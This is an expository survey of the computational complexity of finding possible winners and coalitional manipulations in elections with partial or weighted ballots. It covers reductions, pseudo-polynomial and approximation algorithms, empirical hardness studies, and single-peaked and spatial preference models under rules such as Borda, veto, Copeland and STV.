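The original classification is spread over several papers, with reductions from several puzzles. Chakraborty and Kolaitis (2020), in *The Complexity of Possible Winners on Partial Chains*, prove all the hard cases by reduction from one puzzle, three-dimensional matching. The puzzle is to decide, given a list of triples with one member from each of three equally large sets, whether some of the triples cover every member exactly once. Each incomplete ballot in their proof ranks all but at most two of the candidates.

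### Pairwise and elimination rules

Xia and Conitzer also proved that finding possible winners with equal weights is NP-complete for Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs and the cup, including cups with balanced agendas. The same is true of Bucklin's rule, which elects the candidate who reaches a majority counting the fewest places from the top of each ballot. For example, if a is the only candidate whom more than half of the voters rank among their top two, a wins. Finding possible winners under single transferable vote was already known to be hard.

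Their proof for Copeland again uses exact cover. Candidates p and w start with the same number of pairwise victories, more than anyone else. To win alone, p must also beat d. If there are n elements, this requires p to be above d on n/3 incomplete ballots. Each incomplete ballot fixes w over p, and d over the three element candidates of its subset, so if p is above d, w is above all three. Each element candidate starts with a margin of 3 over w, and each ballot with p above d reduces the margins of its three element candidates by 2. One reduction leaves a margin of 1, but a second gives w another victory, and p no longer wins alone. The ballots with p above d must therefore correspond to subsets that share no elements.

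### How few open pairs are enough

The incomplete ballots in these proofs are nearly complete. In the Borda proof, each one leaves only four pairs open, so it has at most a few completions. The difficulty comes from combining the choices on many ballots.

Dey and Misra (2016), in *On the Exact Amount of Missing Information*, found the smallest number of open pairs per ballot that makes the problem NP-complete. With fewer, it can be solved in polynomial time.

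| Rule | Open pairs per ballot in Xia and Conitzer's proofs | Smallest number that makes the problem NP-complete |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 4 | 2 |
| k-approval, for a fixed k of at least 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Copeland, ties worth more than 0 and less than 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Copeland, ties worth 0 or 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Maximin | 4 | 2 |
| Bucklin | 16 | 2 |

For the scoring rule (2, 1, ..., 1, 0) with m candidates, the problem becomes NP-complete when ballots may have m − 1 open pairs, so the threshold grows with m.

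Borda is easy with one open pair per ballot because the two candidates in the pair must be next to each other. The voter then decides only which of them gets one extra point. If one of them is p, we give the point to p. Otherwise the point goes to one of two rivals, and a network flow can distribute these points as it does under plurality.

This no longer works when the steps between places have different sizes, as under a rule whose scores double from one place to the next. Dey and Misra proved that the problem is then NP-complete even with only one open pair per ballot. They reduced from a version of 3-SAT in which each value of a variable appears in exactly two clauses. Each value has a candidate, and for each variable, one ballot decides which of the two values' candidates gains a large step. That candidate can gain nothing more, but the other can still gain two small steps. Each clause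 also has a candidate, who must give up a small step to the candidate for one of the clause's three values, so at least one of those three must still be able to gain it.

The value that didn't take the large step would have room for only one clause if that step were no larger than the small one. The different step sizes therefore act much like weights, since one ballot can move more points than another. With actual weights, the problem is NP-complete for Borda with three candidates, even with only one open pair per ballot. The earlier reduction shows this if p is ranked first on every incomplete ballot.

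### The correction for Borda

In 2005, Konczak and Lang claimed that the unweighted problem was easy for all scoring rules, including Borda, with any number of candidates. Their claim relied on the faulty test described earlier. Walsh repeated the result in 2007 and used Borda to show how weights make a problem harder. He reported that the problem was NP-complete with weights and three candidates, but polynomial without weights even when the number of candidates is unbounded.

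Xia and Conitzer overturned the second half of that comparison in the 2008 conference version of their paper. Weights make Borda harder when the number of candidates is fixed, but when the number is unbounded, the problem is NP-complete with or without weights.

Their proof left open whether unweighted Borda is also hard when every incomplete ballot is blank, which is the manipulation problem. In 2010, Betzler and Dorn still described this as a prominent open question. Baumeister and Rothe report that two groups independently settled it soon afterwards, showing that manipulating Borda is NP-complete even for a coalition of two voters with equal weights, if the number of candidates is not fixed.

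### Four cases

Voters may have equal or different weights, and the number of candidates may be fixed or growing, which gives four cases. If the problem is hard for a rule with weighted voters and three candidates, it is also hard with weighted voters when any number of candidates is allowed, because three is one of the allowed numbers. The last column of the table therefore covers the two cases with weighted voters.

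Under plurality and veto, the problem is hard only when voters have different weights. Under Borda, either different weights or a growing number of candidates is enough to make it hard. Under approval voting, the problem is easy in all four cases if voters decide about each candidate independently.

| Rule | Equal weights, fixed number of candidates | Equal weights, any number of candidates | Different weights, three candidates or any number |
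|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Borda, 2-approval | easy | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Cup, Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs | easy | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Single transferable vote | easy | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Plurality with runoff | easy | easy for co-winners, NP-complete for sole winners | NP-complete |
| Approval voting with independent decisions | easy | easy | easy |

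## How large the weights must be, and what algorithms can do

A voter of weight 4 with a complete ballot can be replaced by four voters of weight 1, which is how Lang and colleagues define weighted majorities. If the ballot is incomplete, making this replacement and then using the fast methods for equal weights can give the wrong answer, because all four copies must end up with the same ranking.

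In the plurality election built from {1, 1, 4}, p has 7 points, and voters of weights 2, 2 and 8 must each put a or b first. The heaviest voter gives one of these rivals at least 8 points, so p loses. If eight independent voters of weight 1 replaced the heaviest voter, four could choose a and four could choose b. With one weight-2 voter on each side, both rivals would have 6 points and p would win.

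Free copies can do everything the original voter can do, so replacing the voter with them may add possible winners but never removes any. A candidate who can't win with free copies therefore can't win with the original voter either.

### Adding voters one at a time

The hardness with three candidates depends on weights with many digits. When the weights are small, many ways to complete the ballots lead to the same totals, and an algorithm can treat them as a single case.

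Hazon, Aumann and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluation of Election Outcomes under Uncertainty*, use this idea to compute a candidate's chances of winning. To find possible winners under a scoring rule, an algorithm only needs to record which combinations of totals can occur. It starts with all totals at zero and adds the voters one at a time. For each combination recorded so far and each way to complete the next ballot, it adds the new points and records the result if it is new. After the last voter, it checks whether p wins under any recorded combination.

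Here is a run on the smaller plurality elections, where one complete ballot gives p 3 points and each of the other voters must put a or b first. Each pair shows the totals of a and b.

| Incomplete ballots added | Weights 1, 2, 3 | Weights 1, 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| first | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| first two | (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2), (0, 3) | (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) |
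| all three | (6, 0), (5, 1), (4, 2), (3, 3), (2, 4), (1, 5), (0, 6) | (6, 0), (5, 1), (4, 2), (2, 4), (1, 5), (0, 6) |

Candidate p ties for first place only at (3, 3), which is in the first column but not in the second. We can recover the ballots by storing one predecessor with each pair. For example, (3, 3) can come from (3, 0) if the voter of weight 3 chooses b.

The eight completions in each column lead to seven and six different pairs, respectively, so listing pairs instead of completions saves little here. The saving grows quickly with more voters. Sixty voters with weights 1, 2, 3, ..., 60 have more than a quintillion ways to choose between a and b, but their weights add up to 1,830, so only 1,831 pairs are possible. If the sixty weights doubled each time (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), every choice would give a different pair, and the list of pairs would be as long as the list of completions.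 The largest of those weights would have 18 digits.

In general, suppose there are n voters with total weight W and m candidates, and first place earns s points. No total exceeds sW. Each ballot awards a fixed number of points, so m − 1 of the totals determine the last one. The list therefore never has more than (sW + 1)^(m − 1) entries, and each ballot has at most m! completions. The running time is roughly

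n × m! × (sW + 1)^(m − 1).

For the sixty voters above and Borda with three candidates, this takes about 5 billion simple steps, which an ordinary computer can manage. There could be as many as 6⁶⁰ completions, a number with 47 digits.

This algorithm is pseudo-polynomial. For a fixed number of candidates, its running time is polynomial in the values of the weights but not in their number of digits. With three candidates, each additional digit multiplies the bound by about 100, so thirty-digit weights make the list far too long.

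### Other rules and small weights

Some rules need more information from the ballots than totals, and Hazon and colleagues list two alternatives for them. For Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs, the algorithm can record the support in each pairwise contest. For single transferable vote and plurality with runoff, it can record the total weight behind each ranking. With three candidates, the first method records three numbers and the second records six.

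The second version works for every rule in the previous sections, because the winner depends only on the weight behind each ranking. It is also much slower, with a running time of roughly n × m! × (W + 1)^(m! − 1). With three candidates and a total weight of 100, the list can have almost 100 million entries, as many as for 100 equal voters, whereas recording pairwise support takes at most 101³ entries, or about a million.

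If the number of candidates is fixed and the weights are at most polynomial in the number of voters, finding possible winners is therefore easy under all these rules. This is consistent with the reductions from PARTITION, because their weights are small multiples of the numbers in the PARTITION instance, and PARTITION has a pseudo-polynomial algorithm of the same kind.

Hazon and colleagues consider small weights realistic, since hardly anyone would give one voter exponentially more power than another. But weights can have many digits without being very unequal. Two shareholders with 1,000,003 and 1,000,019 shares have practically the same power, and sixty shareholders with holdings of about that size could require a list of 10¹⁶ entries for three-candidate Borda.

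Small weights also don't help if the number of candidates can grow. For plurality, Hazon and colleagues prove this by reduction from bin packing, the problem of fitting items of given sizes into a given number of bins, which is NP-complete even when all the sizes are small. Each item becomes a voter whose weight is the item's size, and each bin becomes a rival of p. These voters all put p last and leave the rest open. Another voter gives p as many points as a bin can hold, so p can share first place exactly when the items fit. For example, suppose p has 5 points and four voters of weight 3 must choose among three rivals. The rivals could take 15 points in total without beating p, and these voters have only 12, but two of them must choose the same rival, who then has at least 6 points and beats p.

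Brelsford, Faliszewski and colleagues prove a similar result for veto with blank ballots in *Approximability of Manipulating Elections*. They start from the problem of whether 3r numbers with sum rB, each between B/4 and B/2, can be split into r groups that each sum to B. In their election, a complete ballot of weight B vetoes p, and each number is the weight of a blank ballot. For p to share first place, each of the r rivals must receive vetoes of total weight at least B. The blank ballots have total weight rB, so they must split into r groups of weight B. Under both plurality and veto, either weights with many digits or a large number of candidates can make the weighted problem hard.

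### A few different weights

Weights with many digits also cause no difficulty when there are only a few distinct weights. Voters with the same weight and the same partial ballot are interchangeable, so the counting method for equal voters works within each group.

Suppose 50 voters have weight 1 and another 50 have weight 10³⁰, and each must put either a or b first. Anywhere from 0 to 50 of the light voters can choose a, and the same is true of the heavy voters, so there are 51 × 51 = 2,601 cases to check. In the election with weights {1, 1, 4}, the same count gives 3 × 2 = 6 cases, the pairs at the bottom of the table.

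With three candidates there are 19 possible ballots, so voters with d different weights fall into at most 19d groups, one for each combination of weight and ballot. For fixed d, the number of combined outcomes is therefore still polynomial in the number of voters. The same holds for any other fixed number of candidates.

A more refined method treats the number of voters in each group who choose each completion as an unknown and writes the condition for p to win as linear inequalities. Lenstra's algorithm quickly finds whole-number solutions to such systems if the number of unknowns is fixed. *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* uses this approach for weighted manipulation with few candidates and few different manipulator weights. The degree of the polynomial that bounds the running time then no longer grows with the number of candidates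 or different weights, but the constant factor does. According to the paper, this factor is too large for practical use in its related bribery algorithm. Without a limit on the number of different weights, weighted manipulation of ranked pairs is NP-complete with five or more candidates.

### Greedy manipulation

If the weights have many digits and are mostly different, a fast algorithm may still find good ballots, though not always the best ones. The main guarantees of this kind cover only manipulation, where the incomplete ballots are entirely blank, because the algorithms must be able to put p first and arrange the other candidates freely.

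Zuckerman and colleagues analysed a greedy algorithm that fills in the blank ballots from heaviest to lightest. It puts p first on each ballot. Under Borda, it then ranks the rivals from the lowest current total to the highest.

The greedy algorithm can fail on the numbers {2, 2, 2, 3, 3}, which have K = 6 and split into 3 + 3 and 2 + 2 + 2. In the Borda reduction, each rival starts with 105 points and the blank ballots have weights 12, 12, 12, 18 and 18. If all of these ballots put p first, p gets 144 points. Splitting the second places evenly by weight gives each rival 141, so p wins. The greedy algorithm puts a second on one ballot of weight 18 and b second on the other, which brings both rivals to 123. It then gives second place on the remaining ballots to a, b and a, so a finishes with 147 points and beats p.

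For Borda with any number of candidates, Zuckerman and colleagues proved that if the original manipulators can make p win, the greedy algorithm succeeds when given extra voters whose total weight is at least that of the heaviest manipulator. In this example the guarantee requires extra weight of 18, but one extra voter of weight 2 is enough. That voter ranks p first and b second, and p wins with 148 points to 147 for a and 137 for b.

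For maximin the guarantee is weaker, since the greedy algorithm may need a second copy of the entire coalition. For plurality with runoff, Zuckerman and colleagues use a different algorithm. It tries each rival as p's opponent in the final, uses as little weight as possible to get that rival there, and gives p the rest. Finding the lightest group of voters that suffices is again a problem about sums of whole numbers, which a dynamic program solves exactly in pseudo-polynomial time. Rounding the weights makes the program faster, but p may then need extra weight, up to a limit the user sets. If this limit is a fixed fraction of the largest weight, the running time is polynomial.

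Such guarantees only make sense if additional manipulators never do harm, but under Copeland they can. Zuckerman and colleagues give an election with four candidates and six voters in which p wins alone because two rivals tie with each other. Any seventh ballot breaks that tie, and the rival it puts ahead then has as many points as p.

With equal weights, the greedy algorithm for Borda uses at most one more manipulator than necessary. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (2011) proves that the problem is NP-hard with two manipulators, so no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the minimum number unless P = NP.

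### Manipulation as scheduling

Xia, Conitzer and Procaccia, in *A Scheduling Approach to Coalitional Manipulation*, found a guarantee for every scoring rule. They treat each rival as a job whose size is the rival's lead over p before the manipulators vote. Each place below first on a ballot is a machine. A ballot that puts p first and a rival in some lower place reduces the rival's lead by the difference between the two scores, so lower places are faster machines. A ballot's weight is how long the machines run with that assignment of jobs.

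In a factory, a job can move from one machine to another at any moment, which corresponds to a voter splitting their weight between several rankings, as free copies can. Known scheduling algorithms solve this version exactly in polynomial time, however many candidates there are and however many digits the weights have. If p can't win when votes are divisible, p can't win with ordinary votes either.

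In the Borda election for {1, 1, 4}, p can win only if votes can be divided. Rivals a and b each lead p by 51 points, and the blank ballots have weights 6, 6 and 24. Ranking a rival last reduces its lead by 2 points per unit of weight, and ranking it second reduces its lead by 1. Ranking a last for 17 units of weight and b last for another 17 removes both leads, using 34 of the manipulators' 36 units.

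With the ballots in the order 6, 6, 24, the switch comes after 5 units of the heaviest ballot. That voter can't split the ballot, so the algorithm gives all of it the ranking of the longer part, with a in second place and b in last. It then adds a new voter of weight 5 for the other part. Candidate p now wins with 82 points to 75 for a and 68 for b.

A suitable algorithm produces a schedule with at most m − 2 such switches. Each switch requires at most one additional voter, whose weight is at most half that of the heaviest manipulator. So with three candidates, one additional voter is enough whenever p can win with divisible votes.

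The algorithm also produces ballots for {1, 1, 4}, although p can't win that election without the additional voter. So its output shows only that p is a possible winner or would become one with slightly more support.

### Rounding the weights

Brelsford and colleagues combine rounding with the dynamic program. Rounding turns long weights into small multiples of a unit, so the program can find the best ballots for the rounded weights. Their method assumes a fixed number of candidates.

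Suppose a Borda election has three candidates and ten manipulators, the heaviest of whom has weight 10³⁰. The method rounds each weight up to a multiple of 10²⁸ to keep the strongest rival's total within 10 percent of the lowest possible value. Every weight is then at most 100 units of 10²⁸, so the list of totals is short.

This leads to an approximation scheme for every scoring rule that gives first place more points than second. For any error ε, the scheme finds votes for the manipulators that improve p's position relative to the strongest rival by at least 1 − ε times the best possible improvement. It runs in time polynomial in the input length and 1/ε. If the original manipulators could have succeeded, the scheme can also guarantee success by adding one voter with ε times the weight of the heaviest manipulator.

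This still doesn't solve the NP-complete problem. In the Borda reduction, each rival starts 18K − 3 points ahead of p, and an even split puts p 3 points ahead, an improvement of 18K. If the numbers narrowly fail to split evenly, the best improvement is 18K − 6. Telling these cases apart requires an ε smaller than 1/(3K). If K has thirty digits, 1/ε has thirty or thirty-one, and the running time is no longer polynomial in the length of the input.

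The theorem doesn't cover veto, where first and second place earn the same number of points. For veto with any number of candidates, Brelsford and colleagues show that no such scheme exists unless P = NP. When weights are small, all improvements are small whole numbers, so a scheme with a small enough ε would find the exact optimum in polynomial time. But the problem is NP-complete even then. The same argument rules out a scheme for k-approval.

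Keller, Hassidim and Hazon (2017), in *New Approximations for Coalitional Manipulation in General Scoring Rules*, object to guarantees that rely on additional voters. A coalition often can't recruit anyone, and under Borda even one new voter increases p's lead by an amount proportional to the number of candidates. Their algorithm for Borda works with the original coalition and any number m of candidates. If W is the total weight and p can win by a margin of the order of W√(m log m), the algorithm finds winning ballots with high probability. The guaranteed error is a small part of the rivals' totals when there are many candidates, but with only three it can be as large as the points at stake, which makes the guarantee of little use.

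### Replacing the ballots by a majority graph

Lang and colleagues proposed a heuristic for the cup that also accepts partial ballots. It first reduces the ballots to a graph with an arrow from x to y if voters with more than half of the total weight have ranked x above y. Pairs without an arrow are open. The heuristic then works through the agenda, as the algorithm for manipulating the cup does, and keeps a candidate on its list if the other side has at least one possible winner who is not certain to beat that candidate.

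The heuristic's running time grows at most as the cube of the number of candidates. Its list always includes every possible winner, so if only one candidate is left, that candidate must win the cup. The list may also include candidates who cannot win, because the heuristic decides each open pair separately and so can combine results that no set of transitive ballots produces.

Suppose there is only one voter, who has ranked a above b and specified nothing else. On the agenda, a meets c and the winner meets b. The graph has one arrow, from a to b, so under the heuristic c can beat a and b can then beat c. But a voter who ranks b above c and c above a must also rank b above a, which contradicts the specified ranking, so only a and c can win.

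The error can grow without limit as candidates are added. Suppose the voter has ranked a above each of b1, ..., bn, and these candidates enter one by one after a has met c. The heuristic then returns all n + 2 candidates, although only a and c are possible winners. With n = 8, it returns 10 candidates instead of 2.

The heuristic also fails in the cup reduction from PARTITION. For both {1, 2, 3} and {1, 1, 4}, the graph has only one arrow, from a to c, and the other two contests are open. The heuristic therefore lists c as a possible winner both times, although c can win only the first election. It uses the total weight of the open ballots but not how that weight is divided among the voters.

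To see how often such errors occur, Lang and colleagues generated random elections with 4, 8, 16 or 32 candidates and 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 voters of equal weight. The voters had fixed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the pairs, and the agendas were either balanced or as unbalanced as possible. Lang and colleagues generated 100 elections for each combination of settings and used an integer program, a system of linear conditions on whole numbers, to find the true possible winners.

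The heuristic returned too many candidates more often as the number of candidates grew, and less often as the number of voters grew. The shape of the agenda made no visible difference. Errors became rarer as the ballots became less complete, because more candidates could then win. With four candidates and 80 percent of the pairs fixed, there were no errors.

When the list was too long, the average error was very small. However, the error is the number of extra candidates divided by both the number of true possible winners and the number of candidates minus one. If a 32-candidate election has one possible winner and the heuristic returns four, the error is only 3/31, or about 10 percent.

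The heuristic took less than a millisecond in every test. The exact method took about 30 seconds for the largest elections, which had 32 candidates and 11 voters, so there is little reason to use the heuristic for elections of this size, since its list may be wrong. All the voters had equal weight, so the tests don't show how either method performs with long, finely balanced weights.

### Hard elections among random ones

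In *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, Walsh tested elections with weighted voters and some blank ballots, using veto with three candidates. In each election, n voters had each vetoed a random candidate and m manipulators had yet to vote. The weights were random numbers up to 256, and n ranged from 36 to 196. Each data point came from 10,000 elections.

Without manipulators, the chosen candidate wins one election in three. As the coalition grows, its chance of success rises smoothly towards 1 and depends on m/√n, where m is the number of manipulators and n the number of other voters. The formula 1 − (2/3)e^(−m/√n) fits the probability well, so ten manipulators facing 100 other voters succeed about 75 percent of the time.

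Walsh decided each election by turning it into a problem of splitting numbers as evenly as possible and using an efficient search algorithm for that problem. The search hardly ever had to try more than one branch, even for coalition sizes at which success was uncertain. Using larger weights, up to 65,536, or drawing weights from a normal distribution made no difference.

Walsh attributes this to the spread of random votes. By the time a coalition is large enough to matter, the other voters' vetoes usually differ so much between the candidates that the coalition has either plenty of weight to spare or clearly too little, so no exact split is necessary. Walsh estimates that the probability of a hard case falls at least as fast as 1/(√m × 2^m). Trying every split of the vetoes takes about 2^m steps, so cases this rare hardly affect the average running time. The estimate relies on assumptions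 about where the hard cases lie, and Walsh calls the argument heuristic.

Hard elections appear when the votes are arranged as in the veto reduction. In what Walsh calls a "hung" election, all the other voters veto p, and the manipulators' total weight is exactly twice that of the other voters. Then p wins only if the manipulators can split their vetoes into two halves of equal weight. The search took much longer when the weights had about as many binary digits as there were manipulators, for example 24 manipulators with weights up to about 17 million. When the weights have fewer digits, many splits are even and the search soon finds one. An even split almost never exists when they have more.

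Adding one voter who vetoed at random made these elections easy again, provided that this voter's weight was similar to a manipulator's. If the voter vetoes p, the manipulators no longer have enough weight. If the voter vetoes a rival, the manipulators have more weight than they need, so a rough split is enough.

Other results also suggest that hard cases are rare. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012) proves that if the ballots are independent and follow the same distribution, the chance of successful manipulation rises smoothly with the size of the coalition for a large class of rules, including veto and single transferable vote. In many other problems, the hardest cases occur at abrupt transitions. For Borda with equal weights, *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010) reports that a simple algorithm found the smallest successful coalition in more than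 99 percent of over 60,000 random elections.

But random ballots are a poor model of real ones. Walsh (2010), in *Where are the hard manipulation problems?*, notes that real votes may be correlated, and Xia and colleagues expect them to favour certain candidates or to form opposing camps. An election between two disciplined blocs can be much closer to a hung election than one with independent random votes.

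Brelsford and colleagues therefore consider an approximation scheme better evidence that manipulation is easy in practice, since its guarantee holds for every election, not just for most elections from some distribution. Their scheme leaves only close contests undecided, but people are most likely to ask whether a candidate can still win when the contest is close.

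## Ballots with a known shape: one-dimensional preferences, truncated ballots and late candidates

The hardness proofs use elections in which any voter may leave any pair of candidates unranked. In real elections the gaps are often more regular. Voters may judge all the candidates on a single left-right line, rank only their favourites, or have voted before the last candidate entered the race. Each of these patterns rules out some of the elections used in the proofs, and for some voting rules it makes finding the possible winners of weighted elections easy again.

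### Single-peaked ballots

Single transferable vote stays hard when all ballots are single-peaked, but several scoring rules don't. Faliszewski and colleagues studied weighted manipulation in elections where everybody knows the order of the candidates on the line and the manipulators' ballots must fit it too. They proved that with three candidates, when first place earns f points, second place s and last place nothing, manipulation is NP-complete if f > 2s > 0 and easy otherwise.

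| Points | Manipulation with any ballots | Manipulation with single-peaked ballots |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), plurality | easy | easy |
| (3, 1, 0) | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| (2, 1, 0), Borda | NP-complete | easy |
| (1, 1, 0), veto | NP-complete | easy |

The earlier Borda reduction doesn't work when ballots must be single-peaked. Its complete ballots, abp and bap, rank p last, and its manipulators must be able to rank p first and divide the second places between a and b. If p is in the middle of the line, the manipulators can do this, but no single-peaked ballot ranks p last. If p is at one end, for example in the order a, b, p, every ballot with p first has b second, so the manipulators can't divide the second places.

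Now suppose p is in the middle and f is at most 2s. On the ballot apb, p gets s points and the two rivals get f between them, so p gets at least the rivals' average. The same is true of bpa and of any ballot with p first. Over all the complete ballots, p therefore has at least the average of a and b, so at most one rival can be ahead of p. The manipulators can all rank p first and that rival last. The other rival gains no more than p does, so the manipulators don't have to split into groups that vote differently, whatever their weights are.

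Under (3, 1, 0), both rivals, a and b, can be ahead of p before the manipulators vote. This happens when the complete ballots are apb and bpa, each of weight 5K, and there is one manipulator of weight ki for each number ki, where the numbers sum to 2K. For K = 3, the complete ballots give p 30 points and each rival 45. If all the manipulators put p first, p finishes with 48, so each rival can gain at most 3 points without passing p. With the numbers {1, 2, 3}, the manipulators can split their second places evenly between the rivals, and all three candidates finish with 48. With {1, 1, 4}, no even split is possible, and one rival gets at least 49.

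The comparison with the average also settles the possible winner problem for three candidates when f is at most 2s and every completion has to be single-peaked. There are two positions to consider:

- If p is in the middle, a ballot that rules out first place for p has only one single-peaked completion. All the others should put p first, and where the order of a and b is still open, they can again all rank the more dangerous rival last.
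- If p is at the end, next to b, then b has at least the average of a and p in every completion. So if p catches up with b, a can't be ahead of either of them. We can complete each ballot separately to give p the best possible result against b.

With three candidates on a known line, finding possible winners under Borda and veto is easy for any weights. Plurality is again the exception, because voters who stand between a and b and rank p last still have to choose a or b. *Reinstating Combinatorial Protections for Manipulation and Bribery* (2015) also proves that bribery, in which somebody pays voters to change their ballots, is easy with weighted single-peaked voters for three-candidate rules with f at most 2s.

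### When an extra candidate makes manipulation easier

Under 3-veto, each voter gives one point to every candidate except their bottom three. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that when ballots are single-peaked, weighted manipulation of this rule is easy with three or four candidates, NP-complete with five, and easy again with six or more.

In the five-candidate election, the order on the line is c, a, p, b, d, and each voter gives one point to each of their top two candidates. One complete ballot of weight K gives its points to c and a, and another to d and b. The top two candidates on a single-peaked ballot are neighbours on the line, so a manipulator who gives p a point must also give one to a or b.

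For K = 3, a and b start with 3 points each and p starts with none. If the manipulators' weights are {1, 2, 3}, p can reach 6 points while a and b gain 3 each, so all three tie. If the weights are {1, 1, 4}, one of p's neighbours gets at least 7 points when the heaviest manipulator supports p, and p gets at most 2 points otherwise.

This proof fails if a sixth candidate is added at the bottom of every ballot, because 3-veto then gives points to three places instead of two. Many of the earlier proofs still work with extra candidates at the bottom. Faliszewski and colleagues present their result as a warning to check, for each rule, whether a proof still works when candidates are added this way.

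They also proved that Borda is hard with four candidates, although it is easy with three. The difficulty in this election and the one for (3, 1, 0) depends on p having rivals on both sides. If p stands at either end of the line, the manipulation can be computed in polynomial time. According to their conclusion, Brandt and colleagues later extended the three-candidate classification to every fixed number of candidates.

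### Voters in known intervals

A campaign may know more about a voter than the order of the candidates on the line. In *Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information*, Imber, Israel and colleagues (2023) assume that each candidate has a known position and that each voter's position lies in a known interval. Voters rank the candidates from nearest to furthest. The model also works with several issues, each forming one dimension of a space.

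On a line, a voter's ranking changes only when the voter crosses the midpoint between two candidates. Suppose a, b, p and c stand at 0, 1, 2 and 5. Their six midpoints divide the line into seven segments:

| Voter's position | Ranking |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | abpc |
| 0.5 to 1 | bapc |
| 1 to 1.5 | bpac |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | pbac |
| 2.5 to 3 | pbca |
| 3 to 3.5 | pcba |
| above 3.5 | cpba |

There are eight single-peaked rankings for this order of candidates. The missing one is bpca, because a voter who likes b best stands to the left of 1.5 and is therefore closer to a than to c.

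An interval can contain more information than a partial ballot. A voter somewhere between 1.4 and 2.6 may rank b and p in either order, and likewise a and c. A partial ballot that leaves both pairs open has four completions, but the interval allows only three rankings.

### Equal weights on a line

Shachnai and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for voters of equal weight under every scoring rule that gives points to a constant number of places, however many candidates there are, such as (2, 1, 0, ..., 0). Finding possible winners under this example rule is NP-complete with arbitrary partial ballots and a growing number of candidates.

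Their algorithm treats the election as a scheduling problem. Each candidate is a time slot, in order from left to right, and each voter is a job. Under (2, 1, 0, ..., 0), a voter's two highest-ranked candidates are neighbours, so each job takes up two consecutive slots. The job uses two machines in the favourite's slot and one in the other. Candidate p can win with M points exactly when all the jobs fit on M machines and every machine is busy in p's slot. The algorithm tries each possible value of M.

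To find a schedule, the algorithm takes the voter whose options reach furthest to the right and tries each slot where that voter's job could start. Suppose it starts at slot t, and another voter's job starts to the right of t but could have started to the left. The two voters can swap ballots without changing any candidate's total, since each can cast the other's ballot. We can therefore assume that every job that could start to the left of t starts no later than t. This divides the remaining voters into a left group and a right group, which affect each other only in the few slots that the first voter's job occupies. The algorithm tries every way of sharing the machines in those slots, then handles each group in the same way.

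With n voters, m candidates and k scoring places, the bound on the running time is proportional to n^(1 + k + 3k²) × m³. For the scoring rule (2, 1, 0, ..., 0), the exponent of n is 15. For the Eurovision Song Contest, which scores ten places, the exponent is 311, so the theorem has no practical use there.

The method requires voters' positions to lie on a line. Imber and colleagues proved that with two or more issues, finding possible winners is NP-complete even for 3-approval with equal weights. When there are only a few candidates, Shachnai and colleagues solve the problem for any number of issues by grouping voters with the same set of possible ballots.

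### Weighted approval on a line

The swap no longer works if the two voters have different weights, because it changes the candidates' totals. Under k-approval, each of a voter's top k candidates gets one point, and k may depend on the number of candidates m. Shachnai and colleagues showed that, with weighted voters, finding possible winners under k-approval is easy if k is at least m/2 for every m, and NP-complete otherwise.

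Veto, where k = m − 1, is therefore easy for one-dimensional preferences with any weights and any number of candidates. Plurality is hard with three or more candidates. 2-approval is easy with four candidates but NP-complete with five.

If k is more than half of m, every voter's top k includes the candidate or candidates in the middle of the line, who get a point from every voter. To share first place, p must also be in every voter's top k, which we can check separately for each voter.

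If k is exactly half of m, no candidate is sure of every point, but one completion is still enough to test. Take 2-approval with candidates w, x, y and z from left to right. Each voter supports one of the pairs wx, xy and yz. By symmetry, we only need to consider w and x as the candidate who is supposed to win:

- For x, everyone who can support x should choose the leftmost pair available to them. This gives y as few points as possible, and w can't overtake x because everyone who supports w also supports x. All the other voters can only choose yz.
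- For w, everyone who can choose wx should do so. The others give y a point in any case, so they should choose yz over xy where they can. This takes points from x, and z can't overtake y.

In both cases, the best choice for each voter doesn't depend on what the others do, so it doesn't matter how the weight is divided among them.

With five candidates, the 3-veto election above also works in this model. We can place c, a, p, b and d at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the two voters with complete ballots at the ends, and the other voters anywhere between 1.6 and 2.4. Those to the left of 2 support a and p, and those to the right support p and b. p can share first place only if the two groups have equal weight.

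### Borda with four candidates on a line

Shachnai and colleagues also proved that Borda with weights is NP-complete on a line with four candidates. They adapted the proof by Faliszewski and colleagues, placing a, b, p and c at 0, 1, 2 and 5 as in the table of rankings. The election consists of:

- a voter of weight 11K who stands between 5 and 6 and ranks cpba,
- a voter of weight 7K who stands between 0.6 and 0.9 and ranks bapc,
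- for each number ki, a voter of weight ki who stands somewhere between 2 and 3.4.

Two of these intervals differ from the published ones. The paper places the voter of weight 7K between 1.6 and 2, where p would be the favourite, but the proof uses the ranking bapc. It also allows the open voters to go as far as 3.5, where p and c are equally close and the paper's tie-breaking rule would put c first.

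With four candidates, Borda gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The first two voters contribute the following totals:

| Ballot | a | b | p | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cpba, weight 11K | 0 | 11K | 22K | 33K |
| bapc, weight 7K | 14K | 21K | 7K | 0 |
| Total | 14K | 32K | 29K | 33K |

The fourth candidate matters because, with only three candidates and p in the middle, a voter who prefers one rival to p still ranks p second. Here the voter of weight 7K ranks p third, behind b and a, which gives b a lead over p of two points per unit of weight. This puts b ahead of p overall, even though c is also ahead.

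The open voters all put p first, which gives p another 3 × 2K = 6K points and a final total of 35K. Their positions determine what the rivals get per unit of weight:

| Position | Ranking | a | b | c | Total weight of these voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 2.5 | pbac | 1 | 2 | 0 | z1 |
| 2.5 to 3 | pbca | 0 | 2 | 1 | z2 |
| 3 to 3.4 | pcba | 0 | 1 | 2 | z3 |

Candidate a can't get more than 16K points and is no threat. For b not to overtake p, we need

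32K + 2z1 + 2z2 + z3 ≤ 35K.

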